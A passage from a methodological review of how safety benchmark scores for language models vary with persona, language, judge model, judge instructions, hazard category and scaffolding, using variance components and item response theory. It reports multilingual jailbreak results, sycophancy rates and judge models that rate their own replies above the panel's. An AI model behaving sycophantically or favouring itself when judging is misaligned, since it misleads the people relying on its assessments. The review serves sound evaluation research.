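| Option order and random noise | 12% |

The 39% combines the effect of the particular wording a rewriter chose for one persona and complaint with any real persona effect that appears in only one of the two rewriters' texts. Priest had only one text from each rewriter for each persona and complaint, so the analysis cannot separate the two effects.

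In a study with only one rewriter, the 47% would vanish, because every version of a complaint would have the same author, and the 39% could not be separated from the persona effects. Persona would then appear to account for about 77% of the remaining variance, although only 3% of it is known to repeat across rewriters.

The choice of rewriter also changed the average decision. Jev chose a monetary remedy for 6.6% of GPT-4o-mini's texts and 7.9% of GPT-5-mini's, while the average gaps between personas were all within 0.5 percentage points. A safety benchmark whose persona prompts all come from one model therefore has a hidden fixed facet, the writer, and measuring its effect requires at least two writers.

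Although the average gaps were small, two persona versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Factual changes introduced in the rewrites explain at most some of these differences. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites. One flagged a material change of fact in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same ones. When Priest excluded the flagged texts, decisions differed almost as often.

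The 1.6% estimate is for one decision model, and Priest chose the variance analysis after seeing the main results. Priest also conveyed the personas only through writing style. Stating an age or profession gives the model more direct information, and the smoking study suggests this can have a large effect. Neither study estimates a variance component for user persona on harmful requests.

### A model of safety across languages

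*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models from five developers on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages. Each model ran at up to four sampling settings, which gave 61 configurations. Every configuration replied ten times to each prompt in each language, producing about 1.9 million replies in total.

Their analysis uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that relates a test-taker's answers to ability and to the difficulty of the questions. Here the test-taker is a model (m), the question is a prompt (i), and each prompt appears in several languages (l). The probability of a safe reply is

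P(safe) = logistic{α(i) × [θ(m) + δ(ml) − β(i) − γ(l) − τ(il)]}

The logistic function is the inverse of the logit, so its output is a probability. The factor α(i) is larger for prompts that more sharply separate safer models from less safe ones. The table describes the other terms and lists the closest variance component in generalizability theory for each.

| Term | Meaning | Component |
|---|---|---|
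| θ(m) | The model's general ability to reply safely | σ²(m) |
| β(i) | How hard the prompt is in English | σ²(i) |
| γ(l) | Extra difficulty of the language for all models and prompts | σ²(l) |
| τ(il) | Extra difficulty of one prompt in one language | σ²(il) |
| δ(ml) | How much safer one model is in one language than the other terms predict | σ²(ml) |

In an invented example with α = 1, a model with θ = 3 has a 4.7% probability of giving an unsafe reply in English to a prompt with β = 0. In another language with γ = 0.5, the probability rises to 7.6%. If the prompt also has a τ of 1 in that language, it rises to 18.2%, and adding a δ of −0.5 for the model raises it to 26.9%.

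The data alone cannot fully separate γ from τ, because raising γ for Thai and lowering every Thai τ by the same amount would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also used a prior that pulls the other τ values towards zero unless the data strongly support a difference.

### Which language effects matter

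Language by itself was a poor predictor of whether a reply was safe. Zhang and colleagues measured prediction with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe reply receives a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Predictions from each language's average rate scored 0.531. The full equation scored 0.940, and removing τ from it lowered the score to 0.888. These scores suggest that the general effect of language is small across this set of models, but that the interaction between prompt and language is substantial.

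A language can make some models less safe and others safer, and averaging over models can cancel out this interaction. English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of Grok's. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that translation into Chinese affected models in different directions.

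Many of the 22 configurations are the same model at another temperature, so they are not independent results. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models. The result is also less certain for DeepSeek, whose overall unsafe rate was about 3%. That is equivalent to nine or ten unsafe prompts per language, so a few prompts could change which language is least safe.

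A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it fails to understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found such replies in 2.2% of cases. After they corrected for these replies, Grok was still 6 to 9 points less safe in English than in each low-resource language (one with little text available for training).

Repeated replies to the same prompt varied more in low-resource languages than in English. An evaluator who estimates the replicate component in English and applies it to Javanese would therefore probably underestimate the noise.

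### Changing the reference language

The equation measures every language effect against English, where γ, τ and δ are all zero. Zhang and colleagues refitted it nine times, using each other language as the reference. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations, and model rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.88.

The prompt-specific results were less stable. Under two different reference languages, the lists of the 100 prompts with the highest τ had an average overlap equivalent to about 55 prompts. That is far more than chance would produce, but evaluators who want to repair individual prompts should check them under several reference languages.

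Using English as the reference also affects any variance component estimated from τ. If a prompt is unusually easy in English, it will look unusually hard in every other language. Each τ is in effect the difference between two deviations, one for the language and one for English. If these deviations vary equally in all languages, the variance of τ is twice the interaction component σ²(il). A generalizability analysis avoids this problem by measuring deviations from the average over languages.

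### Five or ten languages as a sample

MultiJail's ten languages range from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. They are a deliberate selection, and a different mix would give a different variance. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) treated its six African languages as fixed for this reason, so its results apply only to those six.

Whether language is treated as fixed or random matters a great deal when there are few languages. Suppose a model's unsafe rates in five languages are 4%, 5%, 6%, 9% and 16%, which average 8% (the figures are invented and assume no other source of error). If language is fixed, the claim covers only these five, and the choice of languages adds no error. If it is random, the five stand for languages in general, so the average has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval from about 2% to 14%. That interval is valid only if the five languages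 are a random sample.

A developer that supports 40 languages could draw ten of them at random and make a defensible estimate for all 40. Because the test would cover a quarter of the languages, the error variance due to language would be a quarter smaller than if the ten came from an unlimited set. In most other cases, it is better to treat languages as fixed and report a score for each one, with any average weighted by expected use.

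Results from some languages help predict results in others. When Zhang and colleagues left out one language at a time, the equation predicted replies in the omitted language with an AUC of 0.875. But AUC measures only whether safer replies receive higher predictions, not whether the predicted unsafe rate is correct, so testing in the new language is still necessary.

### Translation errors

A translation error in a single prompt goes into τ. If a translator softens every request in one language, the error goes into γ. In both cases, the test materials cause the apparent language effect.

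Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and judged 40 of them (4%) poor or unintelligible. Poor translations were too rare to explain much of the overall variation, but they can produce extreme values. Six of the 50 most extreme values of τ involved severe mistranslations, including one that turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm it. By chance, only about two of the 50 would be expected to involve poor translations.

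Accurate translations can also change a request. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translation scores and extreme τ values, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 referred to institutions specific to one country, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

Even careful translators disagree about which wordings are equivalent. In AfriSyCo, which tests whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, two native-speaker reviews of 36 translated message templates agreed on whether to accept or revise 29, but produced the same final wording for only 23. Some disagreements concerned how certain the speaker should sound, which was part of what the study was testing. One paraphrase in Twi, a language of Ghana, reduced the rate at which Qwen3 adopted the suggested wrong answer from 70.8%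 to 4.2%.

In a pilot's repeated block, an independent translator should therefore produce the second wording in each language, to separate the effect of language from that of one translator's wording.

### Judge errors that depend on language

A judge can also create a language effect if its error rate varies between languages. In another invented example, a model's true unsafe rate is 5% in both English and Javanese. The judge misses 10% of unsafe replies in each language, but wrongly flags 1% of safe replies in English and 4% in Javanese. The measured rates are then 5.5% and 8.3%. More prompts would not remove the gap, because the judge would make errors at the same rates on the new replies.

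Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.2, with two human evaluators. The average κ was 1.0 for Arabic, Korean and Swahili, 0.96 for English, 0.74 for Javanese, and 0.73 for Chinese and Bengali. Each figure comes from only 30 replies, so even perfect agreement is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. The evaluators also relied on machine translation for most languages other than English, which could lead them to make the same mistakes as the judge.

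Disagreement among three judges correlated only weakly with the size of τ (0.10), so it probably does not explain most of the prompt-specific effects. This is weaker evidence about γ, because all three judges could make the same error throughout a language. Detecting that kind of error would require native speakers to label enough replies in each language to estimate the judge's false alarms and misses separately.

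## How much the judge contributes

A safety score reflects the judge's mistakes as well as the model's behaviour. Evaluators who only want to measure the effect of wording or persona still need more than one judge. With a single judge, they cannot distinguish that effect from errors the judge makes more often on some wordings or personas than on others.

In the previous section's Javanese example, a judge's false alarms created a gap between two languages with the same true unsafe rate. False alarms can also create a gap between styles, for instance if a judge wrongly flags more of the safe replies to hypothetical questions because those replies discuss crimes in general terms.

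In a pilot with one judge, the estimates for style (s) and base request (b) are really sums:

estimated style component = σ²(s) + σ²(sj)

estimated request component = σ²(b) + σ²(bj)

The judge's general strictness, σ²(j), appears in neither, because it shifts every label in the same direction. Having a second judge label the same replies separates these terms without further calls to the model under test, but it reveals only the errors on which the two judges differ.

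### Three judges on AILuminate

Messing's AILuminate analysis in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimates how much the judge contributes to variation in safety labels. The 141 items (pairs of prompt and reply) come from 36 demonstration prompts and four models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Three judges labelled each item eight times under every combination of five instruction versions and three temperatures. The 50,760 judgements cost about $12.

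The table's second column gives the largest shares of the variance in the average score. The last two columns show these shares rescaled for smaller designs, with the full design's variance set at 100.

| Component | Full design (3 judges, 5 instructions) | 1 judge, 1 instruction | 3 judges, 3 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8 | 131 | 44 |
| Item × judge | 16.7 | 50 | 17 |
| Items within hazard categories | 20.8 | 21 | 21 |
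| Instruction × judge | 12.4 | 186 | 21 |
| Sum of these four | 93.7 | 388 | 102 |

Messing projects that three judges with three instructions would give a standard error 49% lower than one judge with one instruction, at nine times the cost. The four components in the table reproduce that figure, since √(102/388) is 0.51. They also imply that, at three times the cost, three judges sharing one instruction would lower the standard error by about 39%, but one judge with three instructions would lower it by only 17%. Doubling the items under one judge and one instruction would lower it by 5%.

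The "prompts" that this analysis varies are the judge's instructions. Their average effect is under 0.5% of the variance, but that figure does not measure how much users' phrasing matters.

The judge's share is also very uncertain, because the estimate rests on only three judges. The true judge variance could be anywhere from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times the estimate, according to the best-case intervals given earlier for a facet with three levels. If the estimates of the other components are right, the judge's share could be anywhere from 17% to 97%. In April 2026 the paper recommended doubling the items as the most effective single step, but a later version recommends adding judges first.

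Two features of the data limit what an evaluator can conclude from it. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly about a few borderline replies. The analysis also pools items from four models, so it cannot show whether a judge is harsher on one model than on another. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work.

### Twelve instructions for one judge

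In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) kept the judge fixed and changed its instructions. Six models each replied once, at temperature 0, to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled every reply under each of 12 instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific and actionable information that enables the behaviour in question. Half told the judge to assess a reply claim by claim, and the other half asked for a single overall judgement. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona, and each of the four combinations had three wordings.

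DeepSeek V3's unsafe rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's instruction, a gap of 24.2 points for the same replies. The gap was 17.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies and 2.1 points for GPT-4.1's. Most of the change came from rewording the instruction without changing its type. The gap averaged 13.4 points across all 12 instructions and 10.8 points across three wordings of the same type.

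Zhang does not report variance components, but the published rates for the 72 model-instruction pairs are enough to calculate them with the method used earlier for a small table.

| Source | Standard deviation of the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Differences between models | 8.8 points |
| Instruction, across all models | 4.0 points |
| Model × instruction | 3.6 points |

If a test uses one instruction drawn from this set, the choice of instruction alone gives a standard error of 5.4 points (√(4.0² + 3.6²)) for a model's level and 3.6 points for its standing relative to the other models. Sampling 400 requests adds about 1.6 points when the unsafe rate is 12%. Averaging over three instructions would reduce the 5.4 points to 3.1.

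The models' rankings varied less than their safety scores. DeepSeek was almost always the least safe model and MiniMax M2 the safest. But the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the instruction in 84% of Zhang's resamples of the requests.

The size of the shift also depended on the kind of harm. For copyright requests, the unsafe rate varied by 39.6 points depending on the judge's instructions. The next largest shift was 5.4 points, for misinformation. The rate for harassment did not change, because the judge flagged none of those replies under any instruction. Copyright makes up 100 of the 400 requests and accounts for about four fifths of the movement in the models' average rate. On the other 300 requests, that average cannot have moved by more than about 3.5 points. The shared definition of harm leaves open to interpretation whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts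 as harmful.

The 12 instructions do not seem to be independent samples, because the third wording was the strictest in all four combinations. Its average unsafe rate was 17.0%, compared with 11.0% for the first wording and 8.4% for the second. Zhang suggests that phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" may make the judge stricter, but that cannot explain why the third wording was also the strictest without a persona. The paper prints the system prompts but only outlines the accompanying messages, so the third wordings may have shared some other feature.

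### How a small average effect fits with large shifts

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a judge's instructions matter because they measure different quantities. Messing's figure of under 0.5% is for the instruction's effect averaged over three judges. If an instruction makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the changes cancel in that average and appear instead in the interaction between instruction and judge. Zhang's main analysis has only one judge, so its shifts combine the average effect and the interaction. In the AILuminate table, the interaction rises from 12.4 to 186 when the design shrinks to one judge and one instruction, becoming the largest of the four components.

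Reporting the range widens the contrast, because the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 rates is much larger than a typical difference between two of them. DeepSeek's 12 rates, for example, have a range of 24.2 points but a standard deviation of 8.8. The replies also differ. A quarter of the HarmBench requests concern copyright, while most replies in the AILuminate sample were so clearly safe that every judge agreed.

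A second experiment by Zhang did not cross judges with instructions, and GLM-5 looked like the strictest judge because of the instructions it received. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2 shared the first and second wordings, and GLM-5 used all the third ones. GLM-5 gave an average unsafe rate of 14.2%, against 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax. But Sonnet gave 17.0% under the same third wordings in the main experiment, so GLM-5 was the more lenient of the two when the instructions were the same.

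### Classifiers that read images

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) found the same sensitivity in models that screen images. It tested seven vision-language models with 15 versions of an instruction to classify an input as safe or unsafe. The inputs came from two benchmarks, UnsafeBench (images) and HoliSafe-Bench (images with a written query). The score was the probability that the model's answer would begin with the label for "unsafe".

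For a given input, this probability had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the 15 versions, depending on the model and benchmark. The versions fell into three families, which differed in whether the model could add an explanation after its label and in what format. Rewording within families accounted for 87% of the variance, and differences between families accounted for the other 13%. This agrees with the HarmBench result that surface wording matters more than the type of instruction.

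These figures describe single inputs. They combine a general shift in strictness with changes specific to each input, and only the general shift would remain in an average over thousands of inputs. The figures matter most to someone who uses the classifier as a filter, because each decision then counts separately.

Averaging the 15 probabilities gave a lower log loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions) than even the best single instruction on 13 of the 14 pairs of model and benchmark. Averaging three instructions typically achieved 60% of the improvement from averaging all 15. But the average was still far from reliable. On HoliSafe-Bench, it did worse for five of the seven models than a constant prediction of 40.3%, the share of unsafe images in UnsafeBench's training data.

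Weng and colleagues also tried a different fix, using UnsafeBench's training labels to choose one instruction and adjust its probabilities. On new UnsafeBench images, this did better for all seven models than a similarly adjusted average of all 15 instructions, and it needed one query per image instead of 15. On HoliSafe-Bench, the adjusted average did better for six of the seven. With both methods, thresholds chosen to flag 5% of safe inputs on UnsafeBench flagged 17% to 20% of safe inputs on HoliSafe-Bench. An evaluator who checks a judge against human labels on one set of replies therefore has to check it again when the prompts or the models change.

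### Rotating the judges

Having every judge label every reply is expensive. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose assigning the replies to the judges in turn. With five judges, the first reply goes to judge 1, the second to judge 2, and the sixth to judge 1 again. Each judge labels a fifth of the replies, so each judge's strictness counts equally in the average, as it would if all five had labelled everything. This takes the same number of judge calls as using a single judge.

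Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, and on MindEval, which simulates 50 mental-health support sessions and scores them from 1 to 5 for empathy, safety and clinical quality. The same five models served as respondents and judges. For GPT-5.2's answers on MT-Bench, the variance of a single score was 0.634 between questions, 0.076 between repeated answers and 0.339 between judges, with a residual of 0.564. Judges account for 21% of the total variance. When one judge's scores are averaged over 80 questions, that share rises to 96%, because averaging divides every component except the judge component by 80.

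The table compares four ways to use five judge calls per question. In the formulas, n is the number of questions, B is the number of judge calls per question, and K is the number of judges in the panel. The subscripts r, j and e stand for repeated answers, judges and the residual. The standard errors are calculated from the published components for Llama 3.3 70B and include the variance between questions, σ²(question)/n. The last column gives the share of simulated tests in which the top model differed from the full panel's choice.

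| Assignment | Error variance besides questions | Standard error, Llama 3.3 70B | Different top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | σ²(j) + [σ²(r) + σ²(e)]/(nB) | 0.72 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | [σ²(r) + σ²(j) + σ²(e)]/(nB) | 0.13 | 33% |
| All five judges for one answer | [K·σ²(r) + σ²(e)]/(nB) | 0.13 | 27% |
| Rotation | [σ²(r) + σ²(e)]/(nB) | 0.12 | 20% |

Nearly all of the reduction in the standard error comes from using several judges instead of one. Once the variance between questions is included, rotating the judges is little better than assigning them at random, although rotation was better at identifying the top model in simulated tests that all used the same questions. With one judge call per question, Llama's standard error would be about 0.17 with rotation and 0.73 with a single judge. Making ten times as many calls to a single judge did not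 help, as its choice of top model still differed from the panel's in about half of the simulated tests.

Rotation cancels only each judge's average strictness. If a judge is harsh about particular questions, that remains as noise. The evaluator should shuffle the replies first so that no judge receives mostly one hazard or style. If scores will be reported for each model and hazard category, the evaluator should rotate judges separately within each. A pilot should still have all the judges label the same replies, because with only one judge per reply, the evaluator cannot separate the item-judge interaction from differences between the items.

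### When the judge's strictness cancels out

A judge that is equally strict with every model changes their scores but not the gaps between them. *When No Benchmark Exists* provides some evidence that much of the variation between judges is of this kind. In its test, SimpleAudit, an auditor model talks with the model under test in eight Norwegian scenarios, and a judge rates how serious any failure is. The model under test had a partial η² of 0.52, the auditor 0.28 and the judge 0.25. Partial η² is the share of variance that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors' contributions, so the values can add up to more than 1.

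The more capable judges often differed by one step on the five-step severity scale but seldom disagreed about whether a failure was critical. The paper concludes that the judge matters least of the three when the result is a difference between two models, but it does not measure how much of the judge's share cancels in that difference. The weakest judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% of severe failures as minor or as passes, compared with about 10% for the two largest local judges. These figures use the ratings of GPT-5, another model, as the reference.

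A judge's strictness does not cancel out of comparisons between models when the judge is stricter with some models than with others. In the *CyclicJudge* data, the panel ranked Qwen 2.5 7B last on MT-Bench, but Qwen tied for first when it judged itself. On MindEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own sessions 0.41 points above the panel's average and every other model's sessions below the panel's average. Strictness also varied between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, so an evaluator cannot apply a strictness correction from one benchmark to another.

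### Errors that all the judges share

Everything so far concerns disagreement between judges. Disagreement is measurable without knowing the right answer, but error is not. The average error of a panel has two parts:

panel error = bias shared by all judges + average of each judge's own deviation

Adding judges shrinks only the second part. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the first part is included in the score, because they define the target as the panel's average. Rotation recovers that average efficiently, but the average may still be wrong.

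Adding judges also helps less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a task in which the judges had to recognize contradictions, among other relations between texts. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula for clustered prompts applies to judges as well, and gives

n(eff) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

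The nine judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have made all nine wrong on less than one item in the whole set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing judges from different model families or giving them different styles of instruction did not remove the shared errors. Neither result comes from a safety test, so the exact numbers may differ for safety scores.

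In Messing's comparison with human raters, nine people decided which country each of 50 replies about state institutions favoured. A single combination of judge, instruction and temperature agreed with the human majority 76.3% of the time on average. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%. Replies on which the combinations disagreed were also more often misclassified, so disagreement helps identify replies to check, although it did not reveal all the errors. The human raters agreed with each other only moderately.

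Human labels make it possible to estimate and correct a judge's error rates. If a judge flags a share f of safe replies and misses a share u of unsafe ones, then

true unsafe rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − u)

In the earlier Javanese example, the judge flagged 4% of safe replies and missed 10% of unsafe ones, and the measured rate was 8.3%. The correction gives (0.083 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04 − 0.10), or 5%, which is the true rate. Both error rates are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. If the false-alarm rate f comes from 200 safe replies that people have checked, it adds about 1.5 percentage points to the standard error. If the miss rate u comes from only 50 unsafe replies, it adds less than 0.3 points. When unsafe rates are low, most human checking should therefore go to finding false alarms.

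People should check a random sample of replies, including those on which all the judges agree. Checking only disputed replies takes less work, but it would miss every error that all the judges share.

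## How much hazard category and choice of benchmark contribute

The kind of harm a benchmark covers affects its scores in two ways. Some categories draw more unsafe replies from every model, which is the main effect of hazard, σ²(h). Models can also be weak in different categories, which is the interaction of model and hazard, σ²(mh).

The main effect of hazard category works like the harder set of prompts in the first section, which raised both models' unsafe rates by six points and left the gap between them unchanged. It cancels out when every model is tested on the same categories, but it still affects the level of each score and comparisons between scores from benchmarks with different mixes of categories.

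The interaction adds error to comparisons even when all the models receive identical prompts, because the gap between two models depends on the hazard category. It can reverse the order of the models or only widen or narrow the gap between them, so rankings may stay the same even when σ²(mh) is large.

### Twenty models in ten safety domains

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports tests of commercial models from May and June 2025. The tests used Aymara AI, an evaluation tool that Contreras helped develop. The tool wrote 25 prompts for each of ten safety policies and judged the replies. Contreras removed 24 prompts that the tool had judged inconsistently, leaving 226. The table converts the published safety scores to unsafe rates.

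| Domain | Average unsafe rate | Standard deviation between models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 4.3% | 6.7 points | 0% to 22.7% |
| Malicious use | 8.2% | 9.0 | 0% to 32.0% |
| Hate speech and bias | 8.9% | 10.1 | 0% to 31.8% |
| Illegal activities | 15.4% | 14.2 | 0% to 48.0% |
| Self-harm | 20.5% | 16.3 | 0% to 50.0% |
| Copyright | 23.4% | 21.0 | 0% to 72.7% |
| Child and animal abuse | 25.0% | 16.9 | 4.3% to 56.5% |
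| Sexually explicit content | 40.0% | 24.9 | 0% to 91.3% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 46.2% | 19.5 | 10.0% to 80.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 75.7% | 11.4 | 54.5% to 90.9% |

Averaged over the domains, the models' unsafe rates ranged from 13.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 47.6% for Command R. Contreras points out that Haiku failed on 54.5% of the privacy prompts, while Command R failed on 9.1% of the misinformation prompts. These examples do not show that the models' ranking changes between domains, because no model had a lower rate than Haiku for privacy, and Command R's rate for misinformation was about twice the average.

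Some of the main effect comes from how Contreras built the test. The privacy policy forbids any content falsely attributed to a real person, so a satirical speech counts as unsafe. For sexually explicit content, Contreras gave the tool extra instructions to write more challenging prompts. Different policies and prompts could have changed the order of the domains.

Contreras ran one analysis of variance to compare the models (F = 1.68, p = 0.04) and another to compare the domains (F = 37.37, p < 0.001). In a follow-up test, no two models differed significantly, even though the best scored 34 points higher than the worst. Contreras attributes this to having only ten scores per model.

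Another reason is that a one-way comparison of models treats the differences between domains as noise, although every model was tested on the same domains. A two-way analysis removes those differences before comparing the models. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate the two-way analysis with the method used earlier for a small table.

| Source | Standard deviation | Share of the variance of one domain score |
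|---|---|---|
| Domain, across all models | 21.7 points | 65% |
| Model, across all domains | 9.5 points | 12% |
| Model × domain, with chance | 12.8 points | 23% |

The F value for models rises from 1.68 to about 6.5. A gap of about 21 points between two models would now be significant after the same correction for multiple comparisons, and each of the six safest models beats Command R by more than 30 points.

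Only the two-way analysis estimates the interaction between model and domain, which is needed to tell whether the order of the models depends on the domain. The estimate is rough because the last row of that analysis also includes chance differences from having 20 to 25 prompts per domain. Based on the unsafe rates, chance accounts for at most about 37% of the variance in that row, so the interaction has a standard deviation of at least 10 points, about as large as the overall differences between models.

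If the ten domains are treated as a sample of harms in general, their average has a generalizability coefficient of 0.85 (95% interval roughly 0.72 to 0.93) but a dependability coefficient of only 0.59. An overall score from this test would therefore rank these 20 models fairly well, but its value depends heavily on which domains are included. Leaving out privacy would lower the average unsafe rate from 26.8% to 21.3%.

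### Five models on four benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* reaches a much less favourable result for an average over different benchmarks. The version of October 2026 has 60,112 scored replies from six models on four benchmarks:

- BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions
- a sycophancy test, which checks whether models agree with opinions that the user has expressed
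- a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which rewards models for answering 375 harmless prompts and refusing 125 harmful ones.

The models answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets a model reason and use simple tools in a loop. The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic that reviews the first answer, and map-reduce splits a question into parts and combines the answers. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe replies by 7.3 percentage points, and the other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points.

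The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance of a single reply, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. Much of the benchmark effect comes from the sycophancy test. With direct access, models gave the safe answer 33.8% of the time on that test and 90.8% of the time on BBQ. As with Contreras's domains, this main effect cannot change the order of the models. The interaction between model and benchmark can change the order, and it explained 1.9% of the variance.

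The study's generalizability analysis averages the replies in each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. It treats direct access as one of four scaffolds, and both scaffolds (c) and benchmarks (k) as random:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mc)/n(c) + σ²(mk)/n(k) + σ²(mck)/(n(c)·n(k))]

The complete design has only five models, because an older version of Gemini had answered the sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro. The estimated variance between models, σ²(m), is 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The interaction of model and benchmark makes up 58.8% of the total random variance. That total must leave out the main effect of benchmark, which would be much larger than the interaction. The published coefficients imply that the interaction has a standard deviation of 8 to 9 percentage points.

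The resulting coefficient is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. With eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, the projected coefficient is 0.51. Based on the same variance components, reaching 0.80 would take more than 40 benchmarks, even with eight scaffolds.

The study repeated the calculation in three other ways:

| Data and method | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, five models | 0.251 | 0.000 to 0.879 |
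| Without the sycophancy test | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Before any replies were excluded | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| Six models, by restricted maximum likelihood | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

*Safety Under Scaffolding* concludes that these results do not support using one composite score to decide whether to deploy a model. That is reasonable, since a developer would need evidence that the composite is reliable. But the analysis does not show that the composite is unreliable, because the interval also includes values that most psychometricians would consider good.

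### Why five models cannot settle the matter

The coefficient depends on σ²(m). The true σ²(m) could be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate, based on the best-case interval given earlier for five levels.

The estimate of σ²(m) also depends largely on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which gave safe replies 80.5% of the time overall, compared with between 66.8% and 70.5% for the other four. Opus was also the main model used to build the test software, so any advantage it gained from that would look like a real difference in safety.

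The interval is approximate because the study calculated it by resampling five models with replacement, which allows only 126 different combinations. A typical resample contains three or four distinct models. The coefficient exceeded 0.70 in 18.4% of the resamples, but this does not mean the true coefficient has an 18.4% chance of exceeding 0.70.

Adding more models would help, and an evaluator could do this without changing the benchmarks. More prompts would hardly help, because the study already has thousands of replies per model.

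### Why benchmarks are not hazard categories

The four benchmarks differ in task, answer format and scoring rule as well as in kind of harm, so the 58.8% does not estimate how much a model's safety varies between kinds of harm. Estimating that would require a hazard facet that varies the harm and nothing else. Only 125 of the 2,617 test items are harmful requests that a model should refuse.

Question format alone can change how models rank. In a separate experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* asked 70 sycophancy questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows how often two of the five models gave non-sycophantic answers.

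| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.2 did best of the five models in multiple-choice form, and Opus did best in open-ended form. The scoring also differed, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model labelled the open-ended ones. In the main study, three benchmarks use multiple choice and the fourth uses a judge. Some of the interaction between model and benchmark may therefore be an interaction between model and format or scoring method.

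Contreras's matrix comes closer to isolating hazard as a facet, because one tool wrote all the prompts and judged all the replies. But the policies still differ in strictness, and the judge may be more sensitive to its instructions in some categories than in others.

### Treating the categories as a fixed profile

Evaluators who treat the hazards as fixed can estimate a profile with multivariate generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed in their 1972 book. The method estimates a separate universe score and variance components for each category, as well as covariances, which show whether models that are safer in one category tend to be safer in another.

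An evaluator who still wants one number can calculate a composite, which is a weighted average of the category scores. If a(h) is the weight of category h and the weights add up to 1, the error variance of the composite is

σ²(Δ, composite) = Σ a(h)²·σ²(Δ, h) + 2·Σ a(h)·a(g)·σ(Δ, h, g)

The first sum runs over the categories, and the second runs over every pair of different categories, h and g. The term σ(Δ, h, g) is the covariance between their errors. It is zero if the categories share only the model. If they also share styles, personas or a judge, their errors will usually be correlated. For example, a strict judge raises the unsafe rate in every category.

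Suppose four categories each have a standard error of 2 percentage points (the figures are invented).

| Weights | Standard error with independent errors | With errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each category | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 70% for self-harm, 10% for each of the others | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |

Averaging over categories reduces error less when the categories share sources of error. Leaving the covariances between category errors out of the composite's standard error would make the composite look more precise than it is. Shared errors partly cancel when one category's score is subtracted from another's for the same model, which makes the difference more precise. In this example, its standard error is 2.8 points with independent errors and 2.0 with correlated ones.

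The variance of the composite's universe score has the same form, with the variances and covariances of the models' universe scores in place of those of the errors:

σ²(τ, composite) = Σ a(h)²·σ²(m, h) + 2·Σ a(h)·a(g)·σ(m, h, g)

A negative covariance between two categories reduces this variance. Models that differ greatly in both categories may then get similar composite scores, even if the test measures each category precisely.

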